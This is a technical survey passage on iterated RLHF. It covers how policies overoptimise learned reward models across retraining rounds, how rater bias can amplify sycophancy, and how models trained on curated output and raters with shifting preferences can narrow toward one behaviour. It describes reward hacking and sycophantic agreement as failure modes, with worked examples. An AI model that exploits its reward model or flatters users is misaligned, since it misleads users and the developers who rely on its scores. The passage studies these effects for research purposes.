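Wolf and colleagues extended the gold-model method to four rounds. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models started from Pythia models with 70 or 160 million. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public project for simulating human feedback. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these picks, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the new reward model and the gold model. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

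The most reliable method was to pool the ratings from all rounds and restart the policy from the initial weights each time. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policy had a higher gold score at the same distance from its starting point. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Pooling the ratings from all rounds did better than keeping only the latest ratings or drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the gold score collapsed below zero in the first round. When the policy was restarted each round, the gold score stayed positive in the fourth round under all three ways of choosing ratings.

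Combining reward models was less useful. Averaging their scores or weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger reward models, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

The choice of starting weights had the largest effect on how badly a run could go. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised in the first two rounds and had average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. A policy trained on similarly sampled ratings but restarted each round improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to lost variety in the answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already warned that reward model errors become hard to correct once the policy stops writing diverse answers,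 because raters no longer see anything better to choose.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that interpolates between weights. If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights at the start of round $k$ and $\theta_k'$ for those at the end, the next round starts from

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_k + \eta\,\theta_k' = \theta_k + \eta\,(\theta_k' - \theta_k)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the policy simply continues. Runs with smaller values improved steadily on average, but those that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The right-hand side suggests that this is because each round keeps a fraction $\eta$ of its change, so a harmful change shrinks but stays in the weights until later training reverses it.

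This experiment mainly compares starting weights, so it provides little evidence about fixed reference models. When the researchers interpolated, the penalty measured distance from the start of the current round, so the reference model changed along with the starting weights. The penalty was also too weak to matter much. Many policies reached a KL divergence of 200, where a penalty weight of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward.

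### Fresh ratings or just more of them

With pooling, the reward model in the fourth round is trained on ratings of newer answers, but also on 4,000 ratings instead of 1,000. The increase could matter a lot at this scale, since Gao and colleagues found that their reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A single round with 4,000 ratings of the initial policy's answers would have separated the two effects, but Wolf and colleagues did not run one.

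The runs that kept only the latest 1,000 ratings are more informative because they had no more data than the first round. They still did much better, so recent answers seem to help even without additional data. This configuration had only four seeds, but Anthropic's equal-data comparison in 2022 supports the same conclusion.

Reweighting old ratings may bring some of the benefit of collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as a mismatch between the answers in the reward model's data and those the policy now writes. Its method retrains the reward model during the run and gives more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. However, reweighting can't supply judgments on kinds of answer that nobody has rated.

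The number of ratings may explain why the gains level off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which answers' gold rewards follow a bell curve. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further doesn't help, because the ratings contain too little information to guide it. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

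If pooled ratings grow from 1,000 to 4,000 over four rounds, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, 51% of the total gain from the added ratings on this curve comes in the second round, 29% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the curve can explain only part of it, because Aouad and colleagues assume that researchers choose the comparisons in advance, whereas later rounds use comparisons of a trained policy's answers.

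The plateau may also depend on the training method. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) ran several methods for three rounds on separate batches of prompts. With ordinary DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.4% to 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4% over the three rounds. The paper's own method, which makes the reward more robust and adjusts the labels during training, reached 41.4%, 43.5% and 46.6%, gaining more in the third round than in the second.

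### Closer to the rater, biases included

Wolf and colleagues' experiment counts the gold model as the truth. A narrower gap between learned and gold scores therefore means that the reward model matches its rater more closely, whatever the rater's faults. The learned reward can be split into three parts:

$$r_{\text{learned}} = \text{quality} + \text{rater bias} + \text{learning error}$$

The gold score contains the first two, so the gap measures only the third. Fresh ratings shrink the learning error but leave the rater's bias in place.

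Removing the learning error can make a model more biased. In the earlier example, a rater's 0.05-point preference for agreement raised the model's agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 41% in one round. If the first reward model has too few ratings to learn this preference, agreement stays at 30% until a better reward model learns it. The gold score then improves and the gap closes, while the model becomes more sycophantic.

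The reverse happens if the first reward model exaggerates the bias. For example, if it scores agreement 0.15 points higher, agreement rises to 66%. After retraining corrects the reward to 0.05, a fixed reference model brings agreement back down to 41%. With a moving reference model, agreement rises further, to 76%, because the corrected reward still favours agreement and the new round builds on the old one. Reward models may exaggerate length bias in this way, since length affected the scores of Singhal and colleagues' reward models far more than it affected the ratings.

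The study is good evidence that new ratings reduce exploitation of the reward model, but it could not have detected growth in a bias that the gold model shares. The gold model is a learned approximation of human preferences, so some of the rise in gold score could come from exploiting its mistakes. Wolf and colleagues also did not track agreement or length by round.

A small change to the design would test whether repeated rounds amplify rater bias. The gold model could add a known bonus for agreement when it labels answers and leave the bonus out when it judges the finished policy. If later rounds raised the score with the bonus but lowered the score without it, repetition would be amplifying the rater's bias. A second gold model that did none of the labelling could provide a further check.

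Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spread of rewards, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. They rescaled the learned and gold rewards to the same mean and variance and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In each round, the discrepancy fell at first, then rose as the policy moved far from its start. The rise was sharpest in the first round. This supports the finding that some overoptimisation remained. A low discrepancy is weaker evidence that the two rewards agree, because the measure does not depend on which answer received which reward. Two reward models that ranked answers in opposite orders could still have the same distribution of scores.

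### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can sometimes make a reward model's errors worse. The policy's answers become the next reward model's data, so each answer affects future rewards as well as the current one. They show that an optimiser that took this into account would maximise

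$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters from adding the answer to its data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of shift that raises the average reward. If the reward model overrates an answer, an accurate label will later lower that answer's score, so the second term penalizes the answer now. Standard training omits this term and keeps reinforcing overrated answers.

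Accurate labels should eventually correct such errors, but this seems to depend on the reward model's capacity. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training approached the best possible answer and then drifted away. This was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger network helped. The network also learned only from the latest 50 answers, a much narrower set than Wolf and colleagues' pooled ratings.

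Gauthier and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 500 short iterations, with and without a correction for the missing term. A language model compared the two models' answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the corrected model won 63% of comparisons when the correction used the simulated rater's preferences directly, and 55% when it relied only on how scores changed between successive reward models, which is all a developer would have. These results show that the correction helps, but they don't show that ordinary retraining made the model worse over time. The researchers updated only the reward model's final layer, which limited what it could learn from new labels.

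There is no general guarantee that repeated retraining will reach a reward model that further retraining leaves unchanged. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models that influence their own future data, but it would guarantee this only if small changes in the reward model always caused small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that, since a slight change in reward can make a quite different answer the best one.

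### Rounds in published pipelines

In 2022, Anthropic tried iterated online RLHF with pooled comparisons and a new policy in every round. This combination later did best in Wolf and colleagues' tests. Meta used six rounds for Llama 3, and annotators compared new answers in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the reward model on all the ratings so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. The two answers to a prompt came from different models, which adds variety but could also allow the kind of transfer that Blank and colleagues found.

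Other developers train without new human ratings. *DRIFT*, which carries its weights forward, creates new preference pairs in each round and makes a single pass over them to limit overfitting. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training with an existing open reward model and an added length penalty. It collects no new labels, so any error in that reward model stays the same throughout training.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a long series of training rounds. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats, built between January 2024 and April 2025. The main goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. For each version, the team collected new ratings, retrained the reward model on all batches so far, and began again from Llama 3.1 70B.

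Their reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of preferences in that month's batch but only 56–58% in the next three. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy to 72–74% without reducing it on older batches. This result supports pooling old and new labels, and it comes from human raters and far larger models. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to changes in the product and its users as well as in the policy's answers.

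Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Unlike in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gains did not fade after three rounds, and one of the largest came with version 14. But the team kept adding data and features, including image generation, so the later gains were not due to repetition alone.

Version 12 was the exception, even though its ratings were fresh. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. But a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the policy had overoptimised, and has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

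Engagement was a useful outside check here because it did not come from the reward model, but it has its own biases as a measure of quality. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and they decided not to train directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings.

Earlier versions still influenced each new one, even though training restarted from Llama 3.1. The team fine-tuned each new version partly on high-scoring answers from earlier models, which makes the series a chain of learners with a selection step. The prompts for reinforcement learning also came from recent conversations, so they contained replies that earlier versions had written. In a direct comparison, these recent prompts raised depth of engagement by 10.6% over older ones, but they can also pass on earlier versions' habits.

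Emojis seem to have spread partly because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The share of replies with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and even after the team intervened, it was more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. To find the cause, the researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, so they concluded that it was copying earlier turns. The reward model may also have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis and would remain after they were removed. If copying was the main cause, better ratings would not have stopped the spread. The team now also cleans the prompts.

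## Raters whose preferences shift with the model

The calculations so far assume that raters' preferences stay the same across rounds. But people who read a model's answers every day may get used to them, and then judge new answers by a standard partly shaped by the old ones. A bias could then grow even if the raters started with no preference for it.

### Retraining on what users choose

Most of the theory comes from research on models that train on their own output after users have picked the samples they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study the case in which users' preferences never change. In each round, the model produces $K$ samples, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Image generators such as Midjourney offer users four images per prompt in much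 this way, and public datasets collect the ones they choose. The probability of picking sample $x_k$ extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options:

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \cdots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

This process has no reward model and no penalty, and the next model is not trained on the rejected samples. Even so, when $K$ is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds are therefore equivalent to one round of RLHF with a penalty weight of $1/t$, as they are when the reference model moves each round.

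With few options per choice, the model changes more slowly, because an output's probability can grow at most $K$-fold in a round. For any $K$ of two or more, the average of $e^{r}$ still rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the model's outputs. The rise stops only when everything the model still produces earns the same reward. If the initial model gave the highest-reward outputs some probability, the final model produces only those, in their original proportions.

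The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A rater can therefore create a bias towards a feature without directly preferring it. For example, a rater who values thoroughness might make answers longer.

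### Preferences that follow the model

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the rater's preferences change as well as the model. They describe each output by a unit-length feature vector $\varphi(x)$, which might record its tone or topic. The rater's preference in round $t$ is another vector, $w_t$, and the reward is the inner product of the two, $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$. An output scores highly if its features point in the direction the rater currently likes.

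Raters choose by the same rule as before, except that a sharpness $\tau$ multiplies every reward. A larger $\tau$ means that they pick the higher-reward sample more consistently. The model then trains on a mixture of chosen samples and reference data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the model's probability for an output, $s$ is the share of training data that raters chose, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data. The raters' choices multiply an output's share by $H_t(x)$. When $K$ is large, this factor equals $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$ divided by its average over the model's outputs.

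Finally, the rater's preference moves toward what the updated model produces:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

where $\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$ is the average feature vector of the model's outputs and $a$ is the adaptation rate. (In the paper, $\eta$ stands for $s$ and $\beta$ for $a$.) With $a = 0$, the rater never changes.

Without reference data, Wei and colleagues show that any single output can be a resting point, with a model that produces nothing else and a rater who has come to like exactly its features. They then prove that an output $i$ locks in, meaning that its share approaches 100%, if

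$$1 - p_0(i) \le \varepsilon_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert w_0 - \varphi(i)\rVert \le \frac{\gamma_i}{4}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is output $i$'s smallest reward lead over any rival when the rater's preference matches its features exactly. The tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ must be below $\gamma_i/8$, among other limits. If two outputs have no features in common, $\gamma_i$ is 1, so the theorem applies only to an output that already has more than 87.5% of the probability and a rater who already likes it. It doesn't establish that a small early lead is enough.

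The theorem also requires that no other output has the same features. A rater can't tell outputs with the same features apart, so their relative shares can drift. For instance, a model could converge on a flattering tone without converging on one particular flattering sentence.

### An example with two styles

A smaller case shows that a slight lead can be enough. Suppose a model writes in two styles, A and B, whose features are orthogonal, so liking one implies nothing about liking the other. Let $K$ be very large, the sharpness 1 and the adaptation rate 0.5. Write $p_t$ for the share of A and $g_t$ for A's reward minus B's. Without reference data,

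$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2p_{t+1}-1)$$

The model starts with 55% A and the rater starts indifferent. The last column repeats the example, but half of each training set is reference data split equally between the styles.

| Rounds | Share of A, no reference data | Rater's chance of preferring A to B | Share of A, half reference data |
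|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 56% | 52% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 58% | 53% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 61% | 54% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 95% | 69% | 50.3% |

Without reference data, style A's share stays at 55% in the first round because the rater has no preference. But the rater has now read slightly more A than B and begins to favour A, which increases A's share in the next round. While A's lead is small, it grows by about 39% per round. Style B would have taken over in the same way if the model had started with 45% A. With a permanently indifferent rater, A's share would have stayed at 55%.

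An adapting rater can even come to prefer a behaviour they initially disliked. Suppose a model initially agrees with mistaken users 90% of the time, and the rater initially gives corrections a reward one point higher than agreement. If the rater never changed, agreement would fall to 0.04% after ten rounds. With an adaptation rate of 0.5, it falls to 72% after two rounds, then rises past 99% by the tenth. Anyone who stopped measuring after two rounds would conclude that the rater was correcting the model.

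A fixed reference model stops the growth only if the penalty is strong enough. In the 55/45 example, a penalty weight of 1 would hold A to 60%, but with a weight of 0.25, A would settle at 98%. This is because the reference model limits how far the policy moves for a given reward, while here the reward itself keeps growing.

### Reference data as an anchor

Unlike a penalty, reference data guarantees each output a minimum share, equal to its share of the reference data times $1-s$. If reference data makes up half of each training set and 10% of the reference data is corrections, at least 5% of the model's answers will be corrections, however strongly raters prefer agreement. Perfors and Navarro found a similar anchoring effect when they added observations of the world to human chains.

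The two-style example shows how much reference data is needed to keep an even split stable. When the rater's preference has caught up with the model, choosing turns a small lead $m$ into about $m(1+\tau/2)$, and mixing in balanced reference data multiplies the result by $s$. The lead therefore shrinks if

$$1-s > \frac{\tau}{2+\tau}$$

At sharpness 1, reference data must make up more than a third of the training set to prevent one style from taking over. If it makes up only a fifth, whichever style starts ahead settles at 81%. This threshold does not depend on the adaptation rate, so slower adaptation delays the takeover but does not prevent it.

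Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The model and rater reach the same outcome from any starting point if

$$s\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The constants $L_p$ and $L_w$ bound how strongly the chosen data can respond to changes in the model and in the rater's preference. They describe the worst case and are very large. At sharpness 1, the theorem requires more than 99.7% reference data. At sharpness 5, which the paper's experiments use, it would let raters choose fewer than one training sample in ten billion. The theorem shows that enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point, but it's a poor guide to how much is needed.

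A model that reaches the same outcome from any starting point can still be biased. If the reference data in the example is 60% A and makes up half of the training set, the model always settles at 67% A. The rater adapts to the reference data's leaning toward A and then adds to it.

### Image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues tested their theory with simulated raters. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, an image model generated 10,000 pictures per round and trained on 5,000, for 20 rounds. The sharpness was 5 and the adaptation rate was 0.01. With no reference data and a rater who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. With a rater who preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When reference data made up 90% of each training set, all ten classes stayed close to equal with either rater. When it made up half, the share of aeroplanes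 levelled off at around 50%.

A second type of image model changed more slowly, with aeroplanes reaching 58–59% after ten rounds in each of three runs. For text, the researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news items on four topics. A rater who initially preferred sports pushed the share of sports items above 90% in ten rounds. GPT-2's results fluctuated more, and it did not reproduce equal proportions even when trained only on balanced reference data.

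These experiments support the claim about reference data better than the claim about shifting preferences. The simulated raters began with a strong preference for one class, so Ferbach and colleagues' theory predicts the takeover even if their preferences never change. At an adaptation rate of 0.01, a preference can move only about 18% of the way toward the model's output in 20 rounds. When the researchers raised the rate to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the raters first moved toward the model's still balanced output. A more direct test would start with an indifferent rater and a slightly unbalanced model, as in the two-style example.

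The researchers also tried to protect rare classes with less reference data. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. When balanced reference data made up half of the training set, the four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. Reference data drawn almost entirely from those four classes kept them between 8.4% and 11.3%, although it made up only a third of the training set. For text, a similar design left world news at 14%, just short of its 15% target. A developer could weight reference data toward short answers or polite corrections in the same way, but would have to know in advance which behaviours were at risk.

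### Hostile raters and raters who disagree

Raters may also differ, and some may be trying to do harm. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Genuine users choose by a reward $r$, and hostile users choose by a different reward $\tilde{r}$.

The outcome depends on the covariance between $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde{r}}$ across the model's outputs. If it is positive, hostile raters still tend to pick outputs that genuine users like, and the model keeps improving for those users. If it is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the average reward may swing up and down. Adding real data does not restore the guarantee, but Wei and Zhang show this with a lower bound on the reward, so real data may still work as a defence.

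In the same analysis, honest raters with different tastes can make a model less extreme. Suppose that in the two-style setting, 60% of raters always score A one point higher than B, and the other 40% do the reverse. If each choice comes from one rater looking at many samples, the model settles at 72% A and 28% B. Style B disappears only if fewer than about 27% of raters prefer it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* similarly finds, in theory, that choices based on several reward functions can prevent a model from narrowing even without real data.

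Standard preference training loses this protection because it fits one reward model to everyone's ratings. The same raters would pick A in about 55% of pairwise comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward advantage of 0.19 for A. With a moving reference model, that small advantage would add up until B disappeared, even though 40% of the raters preferred it.

### Models that train on each other's output

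A model may also learn from text that other models wrote and other people selected. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's output. Increasing the share of human-chosen data in a model's training set raises its average reward, which they call alignment, when the model learns only from its own output, but can lower it when the two models also learn from each other.

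When two models learn from each other's output, extra curation can lower the feature it was meant to raise, because a change in one model can come back through the other in a different form. Suppose the curation raises a wanted feature of model 1's output by 1 and lowers a second feature by 2. If model 2 learns from this output and its own text carries 90% of the second change back into the wanted feature, the indirect loss of 1.8 exceeds the direct gain of 1, and the wanted feature ends up 0.8 below where it began.

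Zhang and colleagues construct an example with a text model and an image model in which a direct gain of 1 becomes a loss of 0.5. The calculation is correct at the resting point, but repeated retraining under the paper's update rule would move the models away from that point, so the example does not describe where they would end up.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is more convincing. One image model had a reward for warm colours and the other for cool colours. Each model's training set was half real data and half data chosen by a formula that stood in for human raters. The researchers then raised the chosen share for the warm-colour model to 60%. This increased its reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but reduced it in a setting where that share was higher. The reduction occurred partly because the two models' preferences conflict, so the additional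 data pulled the warm-colour model away from warm colours.

A test with small language models gave less clear results. One model summarised articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other's domain. Their rewards on their own tasks hardly changed. So far there is little evidence that curation backfires in language models, although developers often train on answers from several models.

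### Evidence that people's preferences shift

Whether real raters adapt, and how quickly, is an empirical question. The best evidence on opinions comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

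Evidence on style mostly concerns what people write rather than what they like. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), many studies have found that AI-assisted text tends towards particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. Recent human-written text used as reference data may therefore already carry a model's style. This finding doesn't show whether readers come to prefer that style.

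Two longer studies followed people who talked to AI systems. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. Their preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was also weaker than the neutral group's, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, so there was no general rise in approval.

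In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the style they most wanted to keep using. This is evidence that many people already prefer agreement. To show that exposure strengthens this preference, researchers would need to offer people the same choice before and after several weeks of using one of the chatbots.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured choices before and after exposure. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one afterward, including those who had asked for a person. In a 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but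 only when the conversations became personal. These preferences are about whom to talk to, though, while raters choose between two answers from a model.

The closest evidence on paid raters comes from Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label the themes in excerpts from community discussions, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. The workers often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels and made the model look more accurate when the researchers scored it against the workers' labels. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made workers more confident. Schroeder and colleagues measured the immediate effect of seeing a suggestion next to the text. They didn't ask workers to rank answers, and they didn't test whether the workers' judgments stayed different once the suggestions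 were gone.

Other research suggests that raters' preferences are unstable enough to shift. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and reward models trained on the unstable labels looked normal on standard measures. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But unstable preferences need not shift toward the model, and if they varied at random, they would mostly add noise.

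None of these studies followed paid raters to see whether the answers they read changed their later preferences. This would be hard to test with existing datasets, which, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, rarely record what a rater has already seen and don't reliably identify individual raters.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. A calibration task could measure adaptation if raters judged a fixed set of answer pairs every few weeks. Developers would also need to randomly assign raters to different versions of the model, since fatigue, practice or new instructions could change their judgments over the same period. If raters' choices on the fixed pairs shifted toward answers like those of the version they had been reading, developers could estimate how quickly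 raters adapt. Researchers could test a language model that grades its own answers in the same way, by having each new version judge the fixed pairs.
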